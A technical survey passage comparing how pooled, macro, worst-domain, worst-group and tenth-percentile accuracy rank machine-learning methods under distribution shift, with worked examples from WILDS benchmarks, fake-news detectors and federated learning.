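The true score in these experiments is a worst case, so a measure that includes the worst error has an advantage over one that estimates typical performance. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), researchers first defined the problem of domain generalization as minimising the average error over domains and turned to the worst case later.

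On the coloured digits, the average over the six given domains would have misled developers even if their target had been average performance across all domains. The colour-only model has a mean error of 50% when all 101 domains count equally, but 27.5% on the six, as calculated above, because five of them lie in a narrow range where colour helps. On the corrupted photographs, where Hwang and colleagues drew versions of every source at random, the average ranked algorithms almost as well as worst-plus-gap did, even when the target was worst-case performance.

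In *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains*, Piérard, Deliège and colleagues (2025) studied 40 programs that separate moving objects from the background in 53 videos. They tried to predict how the programs would rank on each video from their results on the others, a target that suits averages better. A ranking from one randomly chosen video puts two programs in the right order on another video only about 62.5% of the time.

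Piérard and colleagues compared ten ways of combining the results, including means and medians, and varied the weight given to each type of error. For 84% of these weightings, a program's mean rank over videos of the same category, such as night scenes, gave the most accurate prediction on average. They did not test a worst-case summary. Their results support averaging for predicting performance on a typical new domain, provided the averaged domains resemble it.

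The built-in shortcuts limit how far the strongest results apply to real data. But the problem also occurs in existing benchmarks, where Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse.

### Other measures from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have proposed or used other measures, but none of the works below repeats Hwang and colleagues' comparison. Some report several measures side by side. *DGSAM* (2025) gives the standard deviation across test domains alongside the average, because a high average may come from domains similar to the training data. In its experiments, the rival method SAGM had a higher average than ERM but gained little or nothing in two domains where ERM was particularly weak. *Where Detectors Fail* reports worst-domain accuracy and differences in error rates between domains. One fake-news detector averaged 88.7% but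 ranged from 97.4% on military news to 75.0% on science. Reporting separate figures avoids setting a fixed weight between the worst case and the spread, but developers must then decide how to trade one against the other.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates a worst case from assumptions about causes. The researcher draws a diagram of which variables affect which and marks the relationships that may change in a new domain. An algorithm then searches for the highest-error domain consistent with the diagram and the training data.

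One of their artificial examples has two known domains and three classifiers. The figures are error rates.

| Information the classifier uses | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Worst possible new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the label and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 90% |
| Causes of the label only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The classifier with the unstable feature has the lowest average error and the lowest worst-domain error on the known domains. The classifier that uses only causes has the smallest gap. None of these summaries selects the classifier that is best in the worst possible domain. Worst-plus-gap is undefined because there are only two known domains.

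Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested algorithms on coloured digits, using training domains in which colour predicted the correct label 80% and 90% of the time. In the worst possible domain, the error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, compared with 50% for guessing and 25% for a classifier trained on grey digits. Group DRO had usually been the best algorithm in Hwang and colleagues' tests, but their training data included domains where colour was misleading.

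Their own training method repeatedly generates the worst possible domain and retrains the classifier on it. It reached an error of about 25%, the lowest achievable. They point out that the comparison is unequal because the other methods had no access to the causal diagram. If the diagram wrongly treats a changing relationship as fixed, the calculated worst case can be too optimistic.

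## Benchmark tables read under more than one metric

Hwang and colleagues built their main datasets around shortcuts that an average can hide. On ordinary benchmarks, whether two summaries disagree depends on where each model makes its errors. Let $\Delta_d$ be model B's accuracy on domain $d$ minus model A's. Then

$$
\text{pooled}_B - \text{pooled}_A = \sum_d w_d\,\Delta_d .
$$

If no $\Delta_d$ is negative, B scores at least as high as A on pooled accuracy, the macro average, every percentile and the worst domain, and A can come out ahead only on a measure of spread. Two models can therefore rank in opposite orders on those four summaries only when each model beats the other in some domain.

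Methods designed for the worst case do not always score best on a worst-case metric. On the ten WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO and, on all but the wheat data, with CORAL and IRM. ERM had the best official score on eight of the ten, including three of the four datasets scored by worst group or tenth percentile. The fourth is CivilComments, where the ranking changes completely.

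### CivilComments: two points lost, fourteen gained

Of the four methods, ERM has the highest pooled accuracy on the test comments, 92.2%, and the lowest worst-group accuracy, 56.0%. Group DRO has a pooled accuracy of 89.9%, which means 23 more errors per thousand comments than ERM, but its worst-group accuracy is 14 points higher, at 70.0%.

Chance differences between training runs can't explain this reversal. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across runs was 3.6 points for ERM and 2.0 for group DRO, which combine to 4.1 points for the difference. The 14-point lead is more than three times that. The order of the methods in the middle is less certain, because IRM's worst-group accuracy of 66.3% was only 0.7 points above CORAL's 65.6%, and their standard deviations were 2.1 and 1.3 points.

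Label reweighting, a much simpler method, does almost as well as group DRO. It gives toxic and harmless comments equal total weight in training and ignores which identities they mention. It scored 89.8% on all comments and 69.2% in the worst group, where it improved on ERM by 13.2 points, compared with 14 for group DRO. Most of ERM's weakness therefore seems to come from the rarity of toxic comments rather than the identities mentioned.

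For example, suppose that one comment in ten is toxic, and that a filter correctly classifies 56% of toxic comments and 96% of harmless ones. Its pooled accuracy is 92.0%. Lowering the score at which it flags a comment might raise its accuracy on toxic comments to 75% and reduce its accuracy on harmless ones to 91%. Pooled accuracy would then fall to 89.4%, while accuracy on the worse of the two groups would rise from 56% to 75%.

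The reversal in this example depends on splitting the groups by label. If the groups were defined by identity alone, each with one toxic comment in ten and the same error rates, accuracy in every group would fall from 92.0% to 89.4%. The original filter would then score higher on worst-group accuracy, as it does on pooled accuracy. To interpret worst-group accuracy in a table, a reader needs to know how the benchmark's designers defined the groups.

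### FMoW: the same winner on three summaries

On the satellite images, ERM's pooled accuracy fell from 59.7% on the training years to 53.0% on the later ones, and its worst-region accuracy fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. Africa was the worst region only on the later images, so accuracy there fell by more than the 26-point drop in the worst-region score.

The ranking of methods changes less here than on CivilComments. The table gives the official scores from Koh and colleagues, with standard deviations across training runs.

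| Method | Worst-region accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.3 | 1.3 |
| CORAL | 31.7 | 1.2 |
| Group DRO | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| IRM | 30.0 | 1.4 |

ERM also has the highest pooled accuracy and the highest macro average over the five regions. With only five regions, the tenth percentile is the same as the worst-region accuracy.

Ranking the four models by the gap between their best and worst regions puts a different one first. CORAL has the smallest gap but also the lowest pooled accuracy. Its worst region is 0.6 points below ERM's, so its gap is smaller only because its best region is more than 0.6 points below ERM's. A reader who took the small gap as a sign of robustness would choose a model that is less accurate than ERM in both its best and worst regions.

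Most of the worst-region differences are too small to rank the methods. ERM leads CORAL by 0.6 points, but their combined standard deviation is 1.8. It leads IRM by 2.3 points, only slightly more than their combined standard deviation of 1.9. The table contains no evidence that the three specialised methods improve accuracy in the worst region, but it doesn't establish that ERM is better than CORAL.

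### Fish: ahead in the worst region, behind on average

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, introduced Fish, the gradient-matching method, which did change the order on FMoW. If $G_i$ is the gradient of the loss in domain $i$, two domains agree on the direction of a step when the inner product $G_i \cdot G_j$ is positive. With $S$ training domains, the objective is

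$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ERM}} - \gamma\,\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i<j} G_i \cdot G_j .
$$

Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Fish approximates the minimisation by copying the network, training the copy on one small batch from each of several domains in turn, and then moving the original network's weights partway towards the copy's.

Shi and colleagues used the first version of WILDS, which divides the data differently, so their scores cannot be compared with those above. On FMoW, Fish reached 34.3% accuracy in the worst region, ERM 31.7%, IRM 31.0% and CORAL 30.5%. ERM had the highest pooled accuracy, followed by Fish. Fish's worst-region lead of 2.6 points over ERM is about twice the combined standard deviation of 1.2, so it is better supported than any difference in the previous table.

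The order of the methods below Fish differs even between the paper's own tables. For the worst region, IRM is ahead of ERM in the main results table, at 33.5% against 32.8%, but behind it in the detailed FMoW table.

Another experiment raises doubts about why Fish works on FMoW. Shi and colleagues ran the same procedure with batches drawn at random instead of by domain, and worst-region accuracy was 33.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. About two thirds of the improvement over ERM therefore remained without domain information. On an artificial dataset in which colour was a misleading shortcut, however, Fish classified every test image correctly when batches were grouped by domain and did no better than guessing when they were random.

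On CivilComments, Fish did better than group DRO on both metrics.

| Method | All comments (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2 | 58.0 |
| Fish | 91.4 | 74.2 |
| Group DRO | 89.4 | 70.4 |
| Reweighting | 88.9 | 67.3 |

ERM still ranks first on pooled accuracy and last on worst-group accuracy, but the other three methods rank in the same order on both. Fish has much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM and loses less than one point of pooled accuracy, so improving the worst group does not always require losing as much pooled accuracy as group DRO does.

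Shi and colleagues infer from ERM's two scores that the model treats the mention of certain identities as a sign of toxicity. That may be part of the explanation, but plain label reweighting succeeded in Koh and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that it is the smaller part.

### Three datasets in one table

Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022), in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, report both average and worst-case scores for three WILDS datasets. Their method adds a layer of several small predictors to a network. Each predictor is tied to a typical kind of input, which the network learns to recognise, and gets more weight when a new input resembles that kind. The layer needs no domain labels. Föll and colleagues either attach it to a network that is already trained (fine-tuning) or train the layer and network together (end to end).

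Some baseline scores differ from those Koh and colleagues reported, so the table should be read on its own. The "average" columns show pooled scores, and the PovertyMap scores are correlations.

| Method | CivilComments average | CivilComments worst | FMoW average | FMoW worst | PovertyMap average | PovertyMap worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.1 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 31.3 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
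| ERM ensemble | 92.1 | 55.6 | 53.6 | 34.3 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| CORAL | 88.7 | 65.6 | 50.1 | 32.8 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| IRM | 88.8 | 66.3 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 | 70.0 | 52.8 | 31.1 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Fish | 89.3 | 75.3 | 51.8 | 34.6 | – | – |
| LISA | 90.1 | 72.9 | 52.8 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Gated units, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 56.0 | 53.1 | 31.9 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Gated units, end to end | 92.3 | 55.9 | 52.7 | 34.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

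On PovertyMap, the two metrics never rank a pair of methods in opposite orders, although some methods are tied. A method that predicts wealth better overall than another also does at least as well in whichever of the urban and rural groups is harder for it.

On CivilComments, methods that ignore the groups in training have an average accuracy of about 92% and a worst-group accuracy of about 56%. Methods that use the groups average 89% to 90%, with a worst-group accuracy between 66% and 75%. Among CORAL, IRM, group DRO, Fish and LISA, which all use the groups, the rank correlation between the two metrics is 0.70. Adding ERM, which ignores them, lowers it to −0.03, which on its own would suggest that the metrics are unrelated. The two metrics rank the methods that use group information in mostly the same order, but give opposite results when those methods are compared with ones that ignore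 it.

FMoW has no such clusters. The rank correlation for the same six methods is −0.09, but two unrelated rankings of six methods would often produce correlations as far from zero as ±0.45. Group DRO's average may also be a copying error, because it matches LISA's down to the standard deviation. CORAL and IRM are ahead of ERM in the worst region here, whereas Koh and colleagues had them behind. When methods differ by only one or two points, a new set of training runs can change their order.

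Föll and colleagues point out that their method improves on ERM in both the average and the worst case, except on CivilComments. On FMoW, the ERM ensemble does about as well as the best version of their layer on both metrics, so the gain there may come from combining several predictors, with or without the weighting. On PovertyMap, the fine-tuned layer beats the ensemble in the worst case, 0.62 to 0.52, though the standard deviations are 0.13 and 0.08.

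The paper also reports pooled accuracy and macro F1, the average of each species' F1 score, on the iWildCam photographs from new cameras. Group DRO had a pooled accuracy of 72.7% and ERM 71.5%, a difference well within their standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.6 points. ERM's macro F1 was clearly higher, at 30.8 compared with 23.8 for group DRO. Someone who saw only the pooled accuracies would consider the methods equal, although group DRO is considerably worse at identifying the average species.

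### Fake-news detectors with equal averages

The recent paper *Where Detectors Fail* compares eight programs that judge whether a news post with an image is fake, including the paper's own, EGMD. The main dataset, Weibo21, contains 9,074 posts from a Chinese social network in nine domains, including finance, health and science. All nine domains appear in training, but society news has 2,615 posts and science has only 236.

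EGMD and a rival, DAMMFND, have nearly the same pooled accuracy, at 91.63% and 91.58%, but differ more in their weakest domains, where they score 89.66% and 86.96%. The macro averages and gaps below are calculated from the published accuracy in each domain. The last column is the paper's own measure of disparity, which is the sum of the absolute differences between each domain's false-positive rate and the overall rate, plus the same sum for false negatives.

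| Detector | Pooled (%) | Macro (%) | Worst (%) | Gap (points) | Error-rate disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGMD | 91.6 | 92.5 | 89.7 | 6.8 | 0.54 |
| DAMMFND | 91.6 | 91.7 | 87.0 | 8.5 | 0.93 |
| MMDFND | 88.7 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 22.4 | 1.59 |
| MiMOE-FND | 86.7 | 86.4 | 83.0 | 7.8 | 0.91 |
| COOLANT | 85.1 | 86.3 | 81.5 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| MFAN | 83.4 | 83.3 | 81.1 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| MRML | 71.7 | 71.3 | 63.6 | 15.6 | 0.56 |
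| FSRU | 70.9 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 5.9 | 0.95 |

Pooled accuracy and the macro average rank all eight detectors in the same order. Ranking by worst-domain accuracy makes one large change, moving MMDFND from third place to sixth because of its 75.0% accuracy on science. The rank correlation between pooled and worst-domain accuracy is still 0.83 because the detectors differ widely in overall quality.

The measures of spread rank the models very differently from the accuracy measures, and they also disagree with each other. FSRU has the lowest pooled accuracy but the second-smallest gap. MRML has the lowest worst-domain accuracy, yet its error-rate disparity is almost as small as EGMD's. MFAN has the smallest gap but the second-largest disparity. One reason the gap and the disparity can disagree is that a domain with more false alarms and fewer missed fakes can have the same accuracy as the others.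 Another is that the share of fake posts ranges from about a quarter in finance to three quarters in disaster news, so equal error rates do not guarantee equal accuracy.

The weakest-domain comparison between EGMD and DAMMFND depends on very few posts. DAMMFND's 86.96% is its accuracy on military news, where it got 20 of 23 posts right. One more correct answer would have raised that score to 91.3% and made finance its weakest domain, at 88.5%. The difference from EGMD would then have shrunk from 2.7 points to 1.2.

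EGMD and DAMMFND may not have been tested on the same military posts, although the paper describes the data splits as identical. EGMD's military score of 94.74% corresponds to 36 correct out of 38, and MMDFND's 97.37% to 37 out of 38, but no number of correct answers on 38 posts gives DAMMFND's 86.96%, even as an average over five runs. Equal averages can still hide unequal domains, but these scores are weak evidence that EGMD is more reliable than DAMMFND on military news.

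Pooled and worst-domain rankings agree more closely on some datasets than on others. On FineFake, a collection of English-language news, the rank correlation is 0.56 for the seven detectors with complete results. On an older Weibo dataset, it is 0.38. There, FSRU ranks second by pooled accuracy (92.7%) but sixth by worst-domain accuracy (74.4%), while COOLANT ranks seventh and third. FSRU's weakest domain is international news, which has only 86 posts in the whole dataset. EGMD is also weakest in that domain, and its score of 88.89% is consistent with eight correct answers out of nine.

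*Where Detectors Fail* also reports an experiment with domains of similar size. It added posts to the rare domains and removed some from the largest, leaving between 1,282 and 1,627 in each. MMDFND's accuracy on science rose from 75.0% to 91.1%, and its gap shrank from 22.4 points to 3.7. Its worst-domain accuracy, previously below DAMMFND's, is now higher, at 89.7% compared with 85.0%. More training data on science probably helped, and a larger test set makes a low score by chance less likely. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

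In a harder test, the researchers trained four detectors on the older Weibo data and tested them on Weibo21. Pooled accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 79.4% and worst-domain accuracy from 58.4% to 74.8%, and the detectors ranked in the same order on both. When models differ this much in every domain, the choice of metric has little effect on their ranking, but it still matters for judging whether any of them is good enough.

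### Languages and dialects as domains

In evaluations of language models, the domains can be languages. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes studies in which models did much worse in languages with little training text, such as Amharic and Sepedi. If such a language supplies only 1% of a benchmark's questions, failure in it will hardly lower the pooled score, as with the small wheat sessions.

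Even a separate score for each language can hide a weak group. The survey cites evidence that models handled messages in Indian languages less well when people typed them in Latin letters instead of the native script. It also cites evidence that models often failed reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standard English. A single score for Hindi or English pools these forms of the language, and the more common form determines most of the result.

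### Rankings across thousands of models

Comparisons of six or eight methods give little evidence of how often rankings agree in general. Larger collections of models give better evidence, but the results depend on which part of the test data is examined. On the satellite images, Miller and colleagues' linear trend held for both pooled and worst-region accuracy, so both summaries ranked the models in broadly the same order. Salaudeen and colleagues found large parts of other test sets where the ranking reverses.

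They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with different architectures, starting points and settings. For every test example $j$, the search then chooses a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 to minimise

$$
\text{corr}\big(\text{ID accuracy},\ \text{OOD accuracy weighted by } s\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2 ,
$$

where the correlation is taken over models and $S$ is the desired number of examples. The second term keeps the selection close to that size. Without it, the search could settle on a handful of odd examples. Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The table gives the largest selection that met this condition.

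| Dataset | Models | OOD test examples | Largest reversed subset | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
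| PACS (photographs and art) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, from a different hospital system. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. An article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, describes this result in terms of patients: some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second.

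These two correlations also limit how well pooled OOD accuracy can predict accuracy on the selected images. If three quantities are measured on the same models, and one has correlations $a$ and $b$ with the other two, the correlation between those two must lie in the range

$$
ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} .
$$

With $a = 0.86$ and $b = -0.60$, the range is −0.92 to −0.11. So models with higher accuracy on the whole collection tended to have lower accuracy on 77% of it. This is possible only if the models differ much more on the remaining images. By a rough calculation that ignores the probit transform, they differ more than three times as much there as on the selected images. A hospital that chose a model by its pooled accuracy would tend to gain a lot of accuracy on about a quarter of its images and lose a little on the rest.

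Salaudeen and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the reversals. Outliers are not the cause, because rank correlations gave similar results. A different mix of labels on the X-rays is not the cause either, since 39% of the selected images had no finding, compared with 38% of the whole collection. The reversal persisted, though its strength changed, when the models used for the search and those used for the check came from different architecture families. Picking the images that looked least like the training data did not reproduce the reversal.

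The selected X-rays have some medical content in common. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest area. Most of the other datasets have no records that could show what their selected examples share. The usual worst-domain score covers only named domains, so it would miss failures on groups that nobody has identified.

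The reversals also depend on which models are compared. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on any of these datasets. On the same selected examples, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The ID examples may have been as new to these models as the OOD examples, or the models may have seen both sets online.

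## Tenth-percentile accuracy across users

When each user is a domain, a benchmark can have thousands of domains with only a few examples in each, so the lowest accuracy depends mostly on luck. Suppose that 1,000 people each supply three test messages, and that a model is right 70% of the time for each person. It will misjudge all three messages for about 27 people, so its worst-user accuracy is zero. A much better model, right 90% of the time for each person, still has a 63% chance of scoring zero for at least one person. Tenth-percentile accuracy, the level that 90% of users reach or exceed, is about 33% for the weaker model and 67% for the better one.

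Both percentiles are well below the model's true accuracy for every user. With so few messages per person, chance alone spreads the scores widely, and a low percentile partly measures that spread.

### Percentiles over devices

Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) introduced *LEAF*, a collection of datasets for testing federated learning, and proposed reporting accuracy at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles across users' devices. They also asked researchers to specify whether an average weights every device or every example equally, since weighting examples equally gives more influence to users with more data.

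Sent140, one of the datasets Caldas and colleagues used, contains tweets labelled as positive or negative, with an average of 2.4 tweets per user. When they included users with as few as three tweets, median accuracy fell only slightly, but the 25th percentile fell sharply. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a user with a single test tweet can only score 0% or 100%. If a model has a 70% chance of being right for each such user, about 30% of them will score 0%, so the 25th percentile for this group will be 0%.

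Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, tried to make accuracy more even across devices. If $F_k(w)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on device $k$, and $p_k$ is that device's weight, their method q-FFL minimises

$$
\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1} .
$$

Setting $q=0$ gives the usual average loss. With a larger $q$, a device's influence on each training step is multiplied by $F_k^q$, so at $q=5$ a device with twice the loss of another has 32 times the influence. As $q$ grows without limit, only the device with the highest loss affects training.

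The table gives the results on test data. The averages are pooled over examples, and the standard deviations are the square roots of the published variances across devices.

| Dataset | $q$ | Average (%) | Worst tenth of devices (%) | Best tenth of devices (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 0 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 95.7 | 17.1 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.7 | 69.9 | 94.0 | 6.9 |
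| Sent140 tweets | 0 | 65.1 | 15.9 | 100.0 | 26.4 |
| Sent140 tweets | 1 | 66.5 | 23.0 | 100.0 | 22.6 |
| Shakespeare's characters | 0 | 51.1 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 9.1 |
| Shakespeare's characters | 0.001 | 52.1 | 42.1 | 69.0 | 7.3 |
| Artificial data | 0 | 80.8 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 26.9 |
| Artificial data | 1 | 79.0 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 21.7 |

On the vehicle data, accuracy on the worst tenth of devices rose by 27 points, while the average hardly changed. Reporting only the average would have hidden almost all of the method's effect. The Shakespeare result is much weaker. Accuracy on the worst tenth rose by 2.4 points, which is less than the combined standard deviation of 3.5 across runs, and accuracy on the best tenth fell by 3.9 points.

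Li and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train for the single worst device used networks of only two or three devices. Pillutla and colleagues later tested q-FFL with $q=10$, which closely approximates this approach, on much larger networks. They compared it with their superquantile method, which trains on the mean loss of a chosen share of users, those served worst. The table converts their published error rates to accuracies.

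| Training minimises the loss of | Handwriting: mean (%) | Handwriting: tenth percentile (%) | Tweets: mean (%) | Tweets: tenth percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, on average | 83.4 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 50.3 |
| The worst 80% | 83.9 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 53.5 |
| The worst 50% | 84.5 | 76.3 | 66.4 | 49.5 |
| The worst 10% | 83.6 | 74.5 | 48.0 | 13.6 |
| The worst user (approximately) | 67.0 | 54.9 | 62.3 | 42.2 |

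These figures are for neural networks, on 1,730 writers and 877 Twitter users. On both datasets, training for the worst user gave a much lower tenth-percentile accuracy than ordinary training. Training for the worst 10% of users seems to match the reported score most closely, but it did less well on the handwriting than training for the worst half, and it collapsed on the tweets. Pillutla and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small number of users behind each update. Their algorithm sampled 50 Twitter users per round and kept only the worst tenth, so each update depended on about five people.

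### Amazon reviews: how much of the shortfall is chance

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict star ratings from review text in the Amazon dataset in WILDS. They trained it on reviews by 1,252 people and tested it on reviews by 1,334 others. Each test reviewer contributed 75 reviews, so pooled accuracy equals the macro average.

With standard training (ERM), the average is 71.9% and the tenth percentile, the 134th-lowest accuracy, is 53.8%. Individual reviewers range from 12% to 100%.

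To see how much variation chance would produce, Koh and colleagues calculated what would happen if the model had the same 71.9% accuracy for everyone. The number of correct predictions for one reviewer would then follow a binomial distribution:

$$
X \sim \text{Binomial}(75,\ 0.719), \qquad \text{mean} = 53.9, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{75 \times 0.719 \times 0.281} = 3.9 .
$$

The standard deviation of 3.9 reviews equals 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. The model would classify 48 or fewer reviews correctly for about 8% of reviewers and 49 or fewer for about 13%, so the tenth percentile would be 49 out of 75, or 65.3%. The published baseline is 65.4%. By the same calculation, the lowest accuracy among the 1,334 reviewers would typically be about 54%. In the real data, accuracy is that low for 134 reviewers.

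It is tempting to split the 18.1-point shortfall at the baseline, with 6.5 points due to chance and 11.6 to real differences between reviewers. That overstates the role of chance, because independent sources of variation add up as variances. In a normal distribution, the tenth percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so a shortfall of 18.1 points implies a standard deviation of about 14.1. Removing the chance part leaves

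$$
\sqrt{14.1^2 - 5.2^2} \approx 13.1 \text{ points}
$$

of real variation. The tenth percentile of the reviewers' true accuracies would then be about $71.9 - 1.28 \times 13.1 = 55\%$. If the accuracies are roughly normal, chance therefore lowers the published score by only about one point.

The lowest accuracy for any reviewer, 12%, can't be explained by chance either, and it is below the 20% expected from picking one of the five ratings at random. That reviewer's star ratings may have little to do with their text. A benchmark scored on its worst user would depend on this reviewer.

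Most of the shortfall is not due to the reviewers being new to the model. On further reviews by people who had contributed to the training data, ERM averaged 74.7%, with a tenth percentile of 57.3%, a gap almost as large as the one for new reviewers. The imbalance between common and rare star ratings does not explain the shortfall either. Giving every rating equal total weight in training, which had worked well for toxic comments, lowered the average to 68.6% and the tenth percentile to 52.0%.

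The 75-review design makes the percentile easier to interpret but limits which reviewers the percentile describes. Koh and colleagues randomly selected reviewers with at least 150 reviews left after filtering. This excludes people who have written only a few reviews, who may well write differently.

### Scores that move in steps

One prediction changes a reviewer's accuracy by $1/75$, or 1.33 points. In a single training run, the tenth percentile can therefore take values such as 52.0%, 53.3% and 54.7%, but nothing in between. Published scores such as 53.8% are averages over three runs.

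This matters for two cases where the average and the tenth percentile appear to rank methods differently. Group DRO has a lower average than CORAL and IRM but a higher tenth percentile. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* that LISA, which trains on blends of two examples, has a lower average than ERM but the best tenth percentile of all the methods they compare. The last column below gives the number of correct predictions at the tenth percentile in each run, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

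| Method | Average (%) | Tenth percentile (%) | Correct out of 75, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.9 | 53.8 | 40, 40, 41 |
| CORAL | 71.1 | 52.9 | 39, 40, 40 |
| IRM | 70.5 | 52.4 | 39, 39, 40 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 53.3 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Label reweighting | 68.6 | 52.0 | 39, 39, 39 |
| LISA | 70.8 | 54.7 | 41, 41, 41 |

Group DRO's lead over CORAL comes from a single step in one of the three runs. LISA's lead over ERM comes from one step in each of two runs. By the normal approximation, only about 20 reviewers have each possible score near the tenth percentile. If a model made one more correct prediction for each of them, or 20 more out of 100,050, the percentile could rise by a full step while the average rose by only 0.02 points.

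Rounding hides small differences between runs, so a standard deviation of zero, as for group DRO and LISA, doesn't mean the result is very precise. In Yao and colleagues' table, group DRO, Fish and two other methods all score 53.3% with a standard deviation of zero, although their averages range from 70.0% to 71.7%.

Koh and colleagues also scored the same models on three further sets of reviewers, which provide a better test of the reversals. Group DRO had a lower average accuracy than CORAL and IRM on all three sets. Its tenth-percentile accuracy was higher than both on two sets, and on the third it tied with CORAL and beat IRM. This consistency suggests that group DRO sacrifices some average accuracy for a better lower tail than CORAL or IRM. But ERM beat group DRO on both measures in all four sets, so the result is no reason to choose group DRO.

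LISA's lead at the tenth percentile is less well supported, because it appears on the test set but not on the validation set. On the 1,334 validation reviewers, LISA's tenth percentile was 55.1% and ERM's was 55.2%. LISA's average was 1.1 points lower than ERM's on both sets, which is a clear loss because the standard deviations of the averages were only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Yao and colleagues point out that LISA is worse on average, but treat the percentile as the more important measure.

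Shi and colleagues had earlier found a similar result on the first version of the dataset, which had 1.4 million reviews. Fish had a lower average than ERM and the same tenth percentile. A tie like this could hide a difference of almost a full step in either direction.

A benchmark could avoid the problem by reporting the share of reviewers for whom the model's accuracy is below a fixed level, such as 55%. With 1,334 reviewers, each one who crosses that level changes the share by about 0.07 percentage points.

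### Reviewers who rate differently

None of these training methods came close to removing the shortfall, perhaps partly because they produce one model for everybody. Two people can both write "works fine" when one gives four stars and the other gives five. A model given only the text must predict the same rating for both, so it will be wrong for at least one. Pillutla and colleagues make this point about their own method. Training on the worst-served users helps when people supply different kinds of input, but it can't make one model right for users who would label the same input differently.

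*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests a remedy on the Amazon data. Its method, DI-ERM, gives the model the review to be rated along with the text of 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. The model therefore has to infer from the person's writing style how generously they rate. For reviewers absent from training, DI-ERM achieved higher average and tenth-percentile accuracy than ordinary training on pooled data. This supports the idea that some of the low accuracy scores come from differences in how people rate, which a model can partly predict. But the method needs earlier text from each user, so it is less useful for people who have written little.

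### Below the tenth percentile

As with the two Arizona wheat sessions, tenth-percentile accuracy doesn't change when the model gets worse on users already below it. On the Amazon test set, 133 reviewers rank below the tenth percentile. If the model got all their reviews wrong, the average would fall by nearly five points, so the average would be the better warning in this case.

Li and colleagues report the mean accuracy over the worst tenth of devices. For reviewers, ERM's mean over the worst tenth would be about 47% if its accuracies were normally distributed with the same average and tenth percentile. If each of the 133 reviewers in that tenth lost ten points, this mean would fall to about 37%, while the average over all reviewers would fall by only one point.

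This measure also changes in much smaller steps. One prediction for one reviewer in the tail moves it by 0.01 points, while the percentile moves in steps of 1.33 points. Extreme cases affect it, but not heavily; raising the 12% reviewer to 47% would increase it by less than 0.3 points. Chance lowers it by about 1.7 points on the same normal approximation, slightly more than it lowers the percentile, because the worst-scoring tenth includes some reviewers whose scores were low by chance.

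Neither measure shows whether the same users have the lowest accuracy from one model to the next. Divi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning*, give an invented example with nine users. Replacing a shared model with personalised ones raises average accuracy from 76.8% to 79.3%, and the lowest accuracy falls only from 69% to 68%. But seven users lose between one and eight points, while the other two gain more than 20. Divi and colleagues propose reporting the share of users who do better with a personalised model than with either the shared model or one trained only on their own data. Among the 12 personalisation methods they surveyed, they found only one whose developers had reported accuracy for each user.

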